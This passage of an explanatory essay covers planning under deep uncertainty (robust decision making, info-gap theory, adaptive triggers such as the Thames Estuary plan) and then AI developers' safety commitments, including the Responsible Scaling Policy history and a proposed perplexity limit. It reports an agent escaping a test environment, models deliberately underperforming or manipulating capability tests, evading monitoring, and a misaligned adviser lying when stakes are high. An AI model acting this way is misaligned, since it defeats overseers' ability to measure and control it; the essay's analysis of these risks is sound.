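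They can sometimes do so anyway. If *p* is 0.2, an ordinary driver who foresees all this will dare in order to put the idea into her head, and she will get −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0 against him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the plan that looks best on its revised beliefs and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they would accept the exploitation. That seems right here, because the stubborn plan is worth −2 by her revised beliefs.

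How to choose *p* remains disputed. One proposal is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when adding a new one. Critics reply that thinking of a new possibility can itself be a reason to change those ratios. It is also unclear whether an open-minded agent would stay open-minded. Other players may give way more readily to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict, so the agent might want to lock its policy in. It would then no longer trust its later self, by Demski and colleagues' definition.

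The imaginary king is a different problem, because the agent had thought of him but gave him too much weight. Macé and colleagues say an agent should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments when it discovers better principles for setting its starting beliefs, but they don't work out how. Their reply therefore answers the objection about unforeseen events better than the one about foolish starting beliefs.

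### People and machines

Demski and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to use tiling theorems to judge when they can trust an AI system, but say the theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice. One reason is that the formulas use the same starting probabilities and the same payoff for both the trusting agent and the agent it trusts. An AI system and its next version might share these, but a person and a machine generally don't, and the person couldn't write hers down.

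*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) allows for a machine with different aims. In its model, an adviser reports its information truthfully with a known probability α, and otherwise sends whatever message would hurt the listener most. The listener wants the highest average result she can guarantee. Dworczak and Smolin proved that she should take moderate advice at face value and treat extreme advice as if it were more moderate, which limits how far a hostile adviser can sway her. For example, if her limit is 80% and the adviser reports 99%, she acts as if it had reported 80%.

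When only two states of the world are possible, an adviser with α below one half is no use to her. Above one half, she can benefit if even slight information would improve her decision. If it wouldn't, the α she needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a house is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and buying it gains her 1 if it is sound and loses her 3 if it isn't. If she follows an adviser who knows the truth, her expected gain is α/2 − 3(1 − α)/2, which is positive only if α is above 75%. If an unsound house would cost her 99, α has to be above 99%.

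When there are more possibilities, an adviser can be useful while being truthful much less often. If a prize is in one of ten boxes, following an adviser that is truthful only 15% of the time still beats guessing at random, which succeeds 10% of the time.

The listener must know α and keep the final decision herself, but she doesn't have to predict the advice or know what a misaligned adviser wants. She could estimate α from the adviser's past reports only if a misaligned adviser would have lied in those too, and it may have had reason to save its lies for a more important decision.

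## Testing plans against many possible futures

A water agency planning for 2050 faces deep uncertainty. It may not have probabilities for rainfall, population or the price of imported water, whereas Dworczak and Smolin's listener had to know how often her adviser told the truth. Planners in this position can look for a plan that works tolerably well in most of the futures they can model, instead of the best plan for the most likely one.

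Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed Robust Decision Making, a well-known method for testing plans against many possible futures, at the American research institute RAND around 2000. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as running the usual analysis backward, with planners starting from a plan and asking which futures would make it fail.

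1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans to compare and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
5. The planners weigh the weaknesses that remain against the cost of removing them.

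The model only has to be right about what would follow from each set of assumptions, so nobody has to believe that any single run will come true. Karl Popper thought science could supply this kind of conditional prediction.

### Three criteria, three answers

Suppose a town is choosing between three water schemes. Its engineers have modelled three futures and estimated what each scheme would be worth in each one. To calculate expected values, they give the first future a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each.

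| Scheme | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 10 | 83 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 40 | 66 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 50 | 55 | 46.5 | 55 | 45 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best plan for that future. In the first future, the best plan yields 100, so B's regret is 30 and C's is 55. In the third future, the best plan yields 55, so A's regret is 45.

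A has the highest expected value, B has the smallest maximum regret, and C has the best worst case, so the engineers could agree on every figure for the three futures and still recommend different schemes.

They can also work out what someone would have to believe to prefer each plan. If the second and third futures are equally likely, A has the highest expected value when the first future's probability is above about 54%, C when it is below about 9%, and B in between. Two engineers who put that probability at 15% and 50% can therefore agree on B without resolving their disagreement about the probability.

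Users of Robust Decision Making often look for a plan with small regret in a wide range of futures, so they have to decide how much regret to accept. If the town accepts a regret of up to 30, B passes in all three futures, C in two and A in one. If it accepts only up to 10, C passes in two, and A and B in one each. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, found no guidance in the method's literature on where to set this limit.

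Regret also depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a scheme D that yields nothing in the first two futures and 120 in the third. None of the three criteria would select D, but it raises the best result in the third future to 120, so B's largest regret becomes 80 and C's becomes 65. Adding D to the list would therefore make the town switch from B to C, even though it does not intend to build D.

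### Finding where a plan fails

Thousands of futures produce too many results to read from a table, so analysts use a technique called scenario discovery. It treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertain assumption. An algorithm then looks for boxes in that space that contain many failures. A box is a set of ranges, such as "rainfall down by at least 10% and population up by at least 20%".

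One common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box around all the runs and considers cutting a thin slice, often about 5% of the runs, from either end of each input's range. A cut might remove the wettest futures, for example, or those with the slowest population growth. The method makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures inside the box, then repeats. Because each slice is thin, a poor early cut does little harm. Once the analysts choose a box, they can set its runs aside and search the rest for another.

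They judge a box by its density, which is the share of runs inside it that fail, and its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cuts | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| After some cuts | 250 | 160 | 64% | 80% |
| After more cuts | 100 | 90 | 90% | 45% |

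Further cuts usually raise density and lower coverage, so the analysts have to choose where to stop. In *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, Lempert (2021) adds interpretability, which requires that the boxes and the conditions defining them be few enough for people to understand.

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study in which David Groves and Lempert tested a water strategy for part of California in 500 futures that differed in 16 respects. They counted the strategy as failing wherever one of 23 alternatives was cheaper by more than a set amount. They settled on two groups of futures, defined by only three factors: population growth, the cost of using water more efficiently, and how much water people would save without being asked. In "Rapid Growth" the strategy supplied too little water, and in "Soft Landing" it paid for too much.

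The strategy failed in 61% of the runs in one box and 63% in the other, and together the boxes contained 75% of its failures. The boxes help draw attention to a weakness, but a manager who took "Rapid Growth" to mean that the strategy would fail would be wrong much of the time.

### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California that was changing quickly from farmland to suburbs. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan, and Lempert and colleagues report the results.

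RAND built a model of the region's water system and used it to test the plan up to 2030 in 200 possible futures. The futures varied in six ways, involving the climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology, and whether the agency would meet its own targets for groundwater and recycling. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

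A statistical analysis traced the failures to three conditions occurring together:

- rainfall and snowfall at least 10% lower;
- a drop of at least 3% in the amount of this water that seeps into the region's aquifers;
- a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

The plan usually did reasonably well if any of the three conditions was absent. The agency therefore only had to prepare for dry futures in which both local supplies and imports suffered.

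RAND then compared several revisions. In one, the agency would start with the same projects but check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set limit, and take corrective action if it had. This change alone cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed nearly all of them, but it would have been the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the five-yearly checks plus more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Even customers who doubted climate change supported the revised plan.

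The agency had no good cost figures for the revisions, so RAND ranked them by how difficult they would be. That makes it hard to say whether the extra recycling and storage, which removed only about five more failures, were worth the trouble.

### Surprises outside the model

A model includes only the uncertainties that analysts put into it. If they never think of an earthquake that breaks the pipes carrying imported water, they can run a million futures without testing the plan against that earthquake. In the same way, the homeowner could not have found the disused well by varying the price of copper.

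Even a single model allows too many futures to test thoroughly. If each of the 16 factors in the Californian study could take only a high or a low value, there would be 65,536 combinations, and 500 runs would cover less than 1% of them. Analysts can partly address this problem by searching for counterexamples. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. They tested these policies in 1,611 futures and found that the combination did best under a wide range of assumptions. They then used an algorithm to search for futures in which that conclusion would be wrong. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none, though it could search only the futures the model allowed.

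After each round, the method encourages people to add futures that the first model left out. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, accepts that experts will be surprised and recommends using several models. Both practices reduce the number of unforeseen contingencies but don't show how many remain.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that a plan that succeeds in very different known futures will also cope better with unknown ones, but they are not sure they would endorse it. The argument seems reasonable when a plan works because it keeps something in reserve. Stored water, for example, helps in any shortage, including one caused by an earthquake. The argument seems weaker when analysts have adjusted a plan until it passes the tests, because the plan may then work better in the model than in the world.

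### Counting futures

Robust Decision Making is meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, but analysts may introduce them without noticing when they choose which futures to test. Suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10%. If the analysts sample evenly between a drop of 20% and no change, the plan fails in half the futures. If they sample evenly between a drop of 20% and a rise of 20%, it fails in a quarter, even though they have learned nothing new about the plan or the climate. For the same reason, the Inland Empire's 120 failures in 200 runs don't mean its plan has a 60% chance of failing.

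Experts usually set these ranges. Helgeson points out that they may choose a wider range when they know less about a factor, which makes that factor more likely to help define the boxes. Some philosophers instead recommend leaving the most uncertain factors out of the description of a decision.

Mogensen and Thorstad show that counting futures is close to assigning them probabilities. Choosing the plan that is good enough in the most futures gives the same answer as treating every future as equally likely and maximizing the chance of a good-enough result. Planners could instead consider many probability estimates and choose the plan that does acceptably under most of them. But if they give half their weight to an estimate of 20% and half to an estimate of 60%, they seem to be committed to a single probability of 40%.

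The last step assumes that one of the estimates is correct and that each estimate's weight is the probability that it is the correct one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest rejecting this assumption. If the evidence supports no single figure, the estimates describe how vague the evidence is, and their weights are not probabilities. They admit that this view fits poorly with the way many planners talk about "unknown" probabilities, as if a correct one existed. Their suggestion also doesn't help anyone who counts futures directly, because exactly one future will happen.

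A planner can avoid much of the difficulty by using the runs only to find where a plan fails, not to score it. The 54% and 9% boundaries between the town's three schemes follow from the schemes' yields, so they would be the same however many futures the engineers had sampled. The objection applies more strongly to the Inland Empire comparison, because RAND ranked plans by their number of failures.

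### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed another approach, info-gap theory, which needs neither probabilities nor a fixed range. The planner starts from a best estimate *ũ* of some uncertain quantity *u* and decides what result would be good enough. The robustness of a plan is the largest error in the estimate that it can tolerate:

α̂ = the largest α for which the plan is good enough whenever |*u* − *ũ*| ≤ α.

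The planner then chooses the plan with the largest α̂. With several uncertain quantities, a region that grows around the estimate replaces the interval.

Suppose the best estimate of annual rainfall is 100 centimetres. One plan is good enough from 85 to 115, so its robustness is 15. Another is good enough from 90 to 200, but its robustness is only 10 because it fails below 90. Info-gap theory favours the first plan, although the second works over a range more than three times as wide.

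Critics, notably the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, have therefore called it a local test, which examines the area around an estimate that may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. Defenders can correctly reply that the region may grow without limit, but it stops growing at the first failure, and nothing beyond that point affects the score.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends the option that gives a good-enough outcome "under the widest set of circumstances". In the rainfall example, the second plan fits that description better than the higher-scoring plan. Info-gap theory seems most useful when the planner trusts the estimate to be roughly right but not exact, as an engineer might with the strength of a steel beam.

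### What justifies the method

Philosophers have asked why anyone should accept a good-enough result in many futures instead of looking for the plan that is most often best. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with a comparison to voting, in which each probability estimate the evidence allows is a voter. Suppose 40% of voters favour a carbon tax alone and 60% favour a tax combined with a subsidy. Then someone proposes a second combination with a larger subsidy, which splits the 60% equally. If each voter names only a favourite, the tax alone now wins with 40%, though most voters prefer either combination to it. If voters can approve every plan they find acceptable, most supporters of one combination will also approve the other, and the split does no harm.

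The comparison works only if the standard for approval is low enough that voters approve options besides their favourite. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by regret. One danger, as Scheme D showed, is that a plan can stop being acceptable merely because someone has added another to the list.

Helgeson examines an earlier stage, when planners decide which futures to distinguish and which plans to consider. Decision theorists usually take both as given, and he credits the newer methods with giving practical advice about them. But scenario discovery builds its boxes around the failures of one plan, often the existing one, so the boxes may poorly describe how the alternatives would fail. Planners can repeat the exercise for a different plan, but they then have several descriptions of the same decision, and decision theorists generally expect deliberation to end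 with one. Helgeson asks for closer scrutiny of the reasons for framing a decision in a particular way, which combine standards of rationality with limits on computing and on what people can take in.

Lempert and his colleagues have said that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and that it does not determine the best strategy. If that is all the method does, it needs less justification, but planners still need some other basis for their final choice.

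It is hard to show that these plans succeed, because their results are decades away. The studies that Mogensen and Thorstad mention examine how people use and perceive the tools today. The Inland Empire's improvement from 120 failures to 25 is also a result from RAND's model, not a record of what happened to the region's water supply.

### When the future responds to the plan

Rainfall doesn't depend on the size of the reservoir, but an agent may change its behaviour once it sees the plan. Helgeson mentions standard advice from decision theory that planners should describe a decision so that the possible futures don't depend on what they choose. The town's table breaks this rule if a hostile rival can see which scheme the town picks and then decide which future comes about.

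Scheme A would then yield only 10. If the town chose B, it would have no reason to regret missing the 100 from A, because the rival would have responded to A differently. Counting the futures in which a plan works would also mislead the town, since a plan that works in 999 futures out of 1,000 is no protection against a rival who can bring about the one in which it fails. The town should judge each scheme by its worst result, as Carroll's orchard owner does with her contracts, and choose C.

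Most agents are less hostile than this rival but, unlike the weather, they respond to the plan. A planner can often make the uncertain quantities independent of the plan again by listing ways people might respond instead of outcomes. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people build more houses when they expect the government to build dams, so how strongly they respond to that expectation is a better choice of uncertain quantity than the number of houses. Analysts can vary the strength of the response between runs and use the model to calculate how many houses would be built under each policy.

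Lempert and colleagues describe a study whose result depended on how a future government would behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded with a federal guarantee against very large losses for insurers who offered this cover. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money or save it.

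RAND modelled the behaviour of insurers and their customers with 17 uncertain parameters, and ran the model thousands of times. The analysts had little idea how a future Congress would treat uninsured owners after an attack, so they varied the compensation from none of the owners' losses to all of them. The level of compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses turned out to be the two parameters that mattered most. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that it would save them money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed the guarantee.

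Congress could hardly pay less than nothing or more than the whole loss, so the analysts here could set bounds on its behaviour without predicting it. Few agents have such a limited range of responses. Vinge's principle implies that a planner can't expect to list the particular moves of an agent more capable than she is, and the agent may choose one she left out. Publishing a test may even help such an agent. RAND's results show that the Inland Empire's original plan was most vulnerable when local supplies were low and imports were short, and anyone selling the agency imported water could use those results to decide when to raise the price.

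The planner's successors also make their own choices. Most of the improvement in the Inland Empire's plan depended on the assumption that later managers would take corrective steps. Robalino and Lempert similarly did not resolve how one legislature could ensure that later ones would follow a climate strategy.

On the Colorado River, the agents are seven American states that share the water. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the federal Bureau of Reclamation began exploring methods for deep uncertainty there in 2012. Its study that year tested the river's management in 23,508 futures and found many in which none of the plans it considered would be enough. In August 2026, the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, had just reached record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department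 Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Cohen (2026), in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, reports that negotiations over the river's future had been stalled for years when the federal government published its own plan. Bolster (2026), in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*, describes the plan's large reductions for Arizona, California and Nevada, and voluntary ones for the states upstream. More modeling would probably not have produced an agreement, because states can agree about when the river will run short and still disagree about who should use less.

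## Plans that say in advance when they will change

The Inland Empire's water agency built a trigger into its revised plan by setting a limit on the gap between supply and demand. A trigger is a measured value that, once reached, requires planners to take a step chosen in advance. It allows planners to delay a decision until they know more, without letting their successors delay it forever.

### What waiting is worth

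A hypothetical regional government is deciding whether to build a dam that it could never remove. The dam will be worth either +60 or −40, with equal odds, so building it now is worth 10 on average. If the government will know in five years which it is, it can wait and build only if the dam is worth 60. It then gains 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 30. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that average by more than 20.

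In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, pointed out that someone who compares building now only with never building will build too readily, because she leaves out the possibility of building later. Henry showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk will make this mistake if she replaces every uncertain quantity with its average.

The 20 is half of the 40 that the government avoids losing. If the good outcome were worth 100 instead of 60, building now and waiting would each gain 20 on average, so the difference between them would stay the same. If the bad outcome were −60 instead of −40, the difference would grow to 30. *Commitment as Irreversible Investment* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1992) calls this the bad news principle, because only the bad outcomes affect the value of waiting.

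They apply it to a regulator considering a permanent commitment not to rescue failing banks. The first of two periods is good, and the second is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good period, refusing to rescue banks is worth 6.2 and rescuing them is worth 4.2. In a bad period, a refusal could start a panic and is worth 0, while a rescue is still worth 4.2.

| Regulator's policy | Average total |
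|---|---|
| Commit now to refusing | 9.3 |
| Rescue banks in both periods | 8.4 |
| Rescue banks now, decide again next period | 9.4 |
| Commit now to refusing, except in bad periods | 11.4 |

A regulator who had to choose between the first two policies now would commit, but one who can decide again next period does slightly better by waiting. The last policy beats both and removes the reason to wait, because its rule already includes the right response to bad news. A planner who can write such a rule should do so now, but someone will then have to recognise a bad period when it comes.

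Waiting also has to be safe. If a city puts off raising its sea walls until it is certain how much the sea will rise, it may flood first, and the flood would be as irreversible as building a dam.

### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat turned these ideas into a planning method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. They observe that most measures eventually stop being good enough. A planner may not know when a sea wall will become inadequate, but an engineer can tell her how much sea-level rise it can withstand. She works out this limit for every measure, then maps the possible sequences of measures. The result looks like an underground railway map, where each line is a measure and each station is a point where she can change to another.

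Take a town whose wall can cope with a rise of 50 centimetres. After that it will need a barrier across the river, which would take 20 years to design, finance and build. The sea there rises by at most 1 centimetre a year. The town must therefore start on the barrier when the rise reaches

trigger = limit − fastest rate × time needed = 50 − 1 × 20 = 30 centimetres.

If the sea rises at the fastest rate, the town will reach the trigger in 30 years, and at half that rate in 60. The town doesn't have to know which rate is right. For now it only maintains the wall, reads the tide gauge, and stops anyone from building on the land the barrier would need. Reserving that land costs little today and lets the town build the barrier later.

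Sea level also goes up and down from year to year. If the town needs five years of readings to tell a lasting rise from ordinary variation, it should lower the trigger to 25.

The method relies on an assumed maximum rate of sea-level rise instead of a forecast of when the sea will reach the wall's limit, and it fails if that rate is too low. At 2 centimetres a year, the sea would pass the limit 10 years after reaching 30 centimetres, with the barrier half built. So the town should watch the rate as well as the level. The longer the barrier takes to build, the less time the town can wait. If it took 50 years, the trigger would be zero and the town would have to start today.

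### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects London and the towns downriver against the sea. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, published it in 2012. The agency planned for the sea to rise about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also checked what it could do if the sea rose far more.

Its first stage, up to 2034, was mostly to maintain and improve existing defences and keep land free for later ones. Higher river walls would follow, by 2065 at the latest upstream of the Thames Barrier, the set of movable gates that has closed off the river during dangerous tides since the early 1980s. By 2050 the Agency would choose between improving the Barrier and building a new one, so that the work could be finished by 2070.

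The Agency chose ten indicators to watch, including sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. It would review them every five years and the whole plan every ten. If an indicator changed faster than expected, the Agency could bring the decisions forward.

The plan changed in 2023, after its first ten-year review. The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the decision about the Barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. Sea level matters partly because it affects how often the Barrier must close. Its operators closed it 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. Each closure adds wear and leaves less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream allow the operators to leave the gates open on more tides.

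The triggers governed this revision only loosely. No reading reached a level that obliged anybody to start building. Instead, the Agency considered the readings and newer projections at a scheduled review and used its judgement to change its own dates. It was bound by its promise to look again after ten years, and this was enough to correct two deadlines by a decade or more. Moving a deadline is easy, though, and the harder test will come when someone has to pay for the walls, many of which belong to private owners, and when a government has to fund a barrier.

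### What makes a trigger bind

The homeowner might tell her builder to stop work and phone her if the bedroom wall becomes damp. He could reasonably argue about what counts as damp, so she gives him a moisture meter and tells him to stop if it reads 20%. He loses a week's work if he stops, and he could take the reading on the driest patch, so she would do better to have a neighbour take it. The threshold also has to be low enough that an engineer has time to arrive before the wall gives way.

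A trigger binds a party to the extent that people can measure it, the party can't easily manipulate it, it comes early enough for the response, and someone else judges whether it has been reached. The bound party also shouldn't be able to change the threshold, because a builder who can raise it from 20% to 30% whenever the reading is 21% isn't restricted by it.

Sea level meets these standards well. Anyone can read a tide gauge, the plan doesn't affect the sea's level, and nobody gains much by faking the readings.

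### AI developers' if-then commitments

Some AI developers have set triggers for their own systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these developers specify in advance which capabilities would create intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. An example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a given capability level. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

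Anthropic reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic (2026) also listed some of its own lapses in its public log of the changes. Readers can follow individual promises through the log, the announcement, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

| What Anthropic undertook | What happened |
|---|---|
| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons | Kept, in May 2025 |
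| Make ASL-3 security cover every insider except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Weakened the same month to leave out all sophisticated insiders |
| Test models every three months | Missed by three days, then relaxed to six months in October 2024 |
| Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |
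| Find ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as outside testers do, by January 2027 | Completed in October 2026, but as a public goal, not a firm commitment |

The first of these is the clearest success. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers, and it applied the safeguards without being sure that any model had reached the threshold.

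That uncertainty was also the main weakness. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic's early policy tried to leave a margin for this. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods.

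A later trigger is harder still to measure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one threshold is met if AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Checking whether the threshold has been met means comparing actual progress with the progress that would have occurred without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.

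An outside organisation can at least examine the evidence, as METR, which evaluates AI systems, did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence, which is still better than having only Anthropic's account.

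### The promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards could not keep up. The word "implicitly" weakens the promise, and a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to use interim measures if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Still, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

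Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, though it has promised to follow them in some circumstances if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a board member's comment that the new approach avoids tying the company to the mast. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

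Anthropic's argument about rivals may well be right. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does, whereas the town with the sea wall is safer if it builds a barrier, whatever its neighbours do. But Anthropic had already expected in 2023 that it could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. When they weren't, it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that would have been hardest to comply with.

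An adaptive plan has a rule for changing the action when conditions change. Anthropic changed the rule itself, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Its promise to pause was therefore not binding, because the company, unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, could release itself.

OpenAI had allowed for the same problem in the April 2025 revision of its own framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed the risks had changed and publicly announced the adjustment. This is more honest than an unconditional promise the company might not keep, but it lets a rival trigger the exception.

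Developers can also pause without a trigger. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay might be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. These pauses cost the companies money, which is evidence that they take some risks seriously. But the pauses are entirely discretionary, because each company decides when to resume and has a financial reason to do so early.

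Anthropic is working on more formal arrangements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessors have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to write a policy on the speed of research.

### A limit measured by perplexity

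Companies that hesitate to stop alone could agree on a common trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the proposal eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen over time, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

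Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to give a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gives the true next word probability *p*, its loss on that word is −log *p*, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*).

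A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers promise not to go below.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity as defined above can't be less than 1, so these figures must be on a related scale. Each drop came with new skills, most recently in research mathematics. This record is the best argument for the measure. Developers already calculate this single number, and it has kept tracking progress while models became too capable for one test after another.

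The proposal is incomplete as a commitment. Pachocki wants developers to agree on ways of checking each other's safety claims, and Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That conclusion fits the current text, but it seems premature for an opening offer.

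Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

It misses what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's combined capability score.

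| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

As loss fell, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could get around the limit with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Triggers that restrain whoever scores well generally have this problem, because it is easy to do badly on purpose, as a student can in an examination. In capability tests, the model itself might do this. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

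His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train and be ready to move faster when it ended.

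Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. The last requires comparison with a baseline no one can observe, and Anthropic already has trouble making that same comparison for its own threshold.

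## Promises that fail when power shifts

Even if AI developers agreed on a limit that everybody could measure, the agreement might not last. A company that accepts a limit while it is behind may want to drop it once it is ahead, and its rivals can foresee this when they decide whether to sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have studied it mainly as a cause of war.

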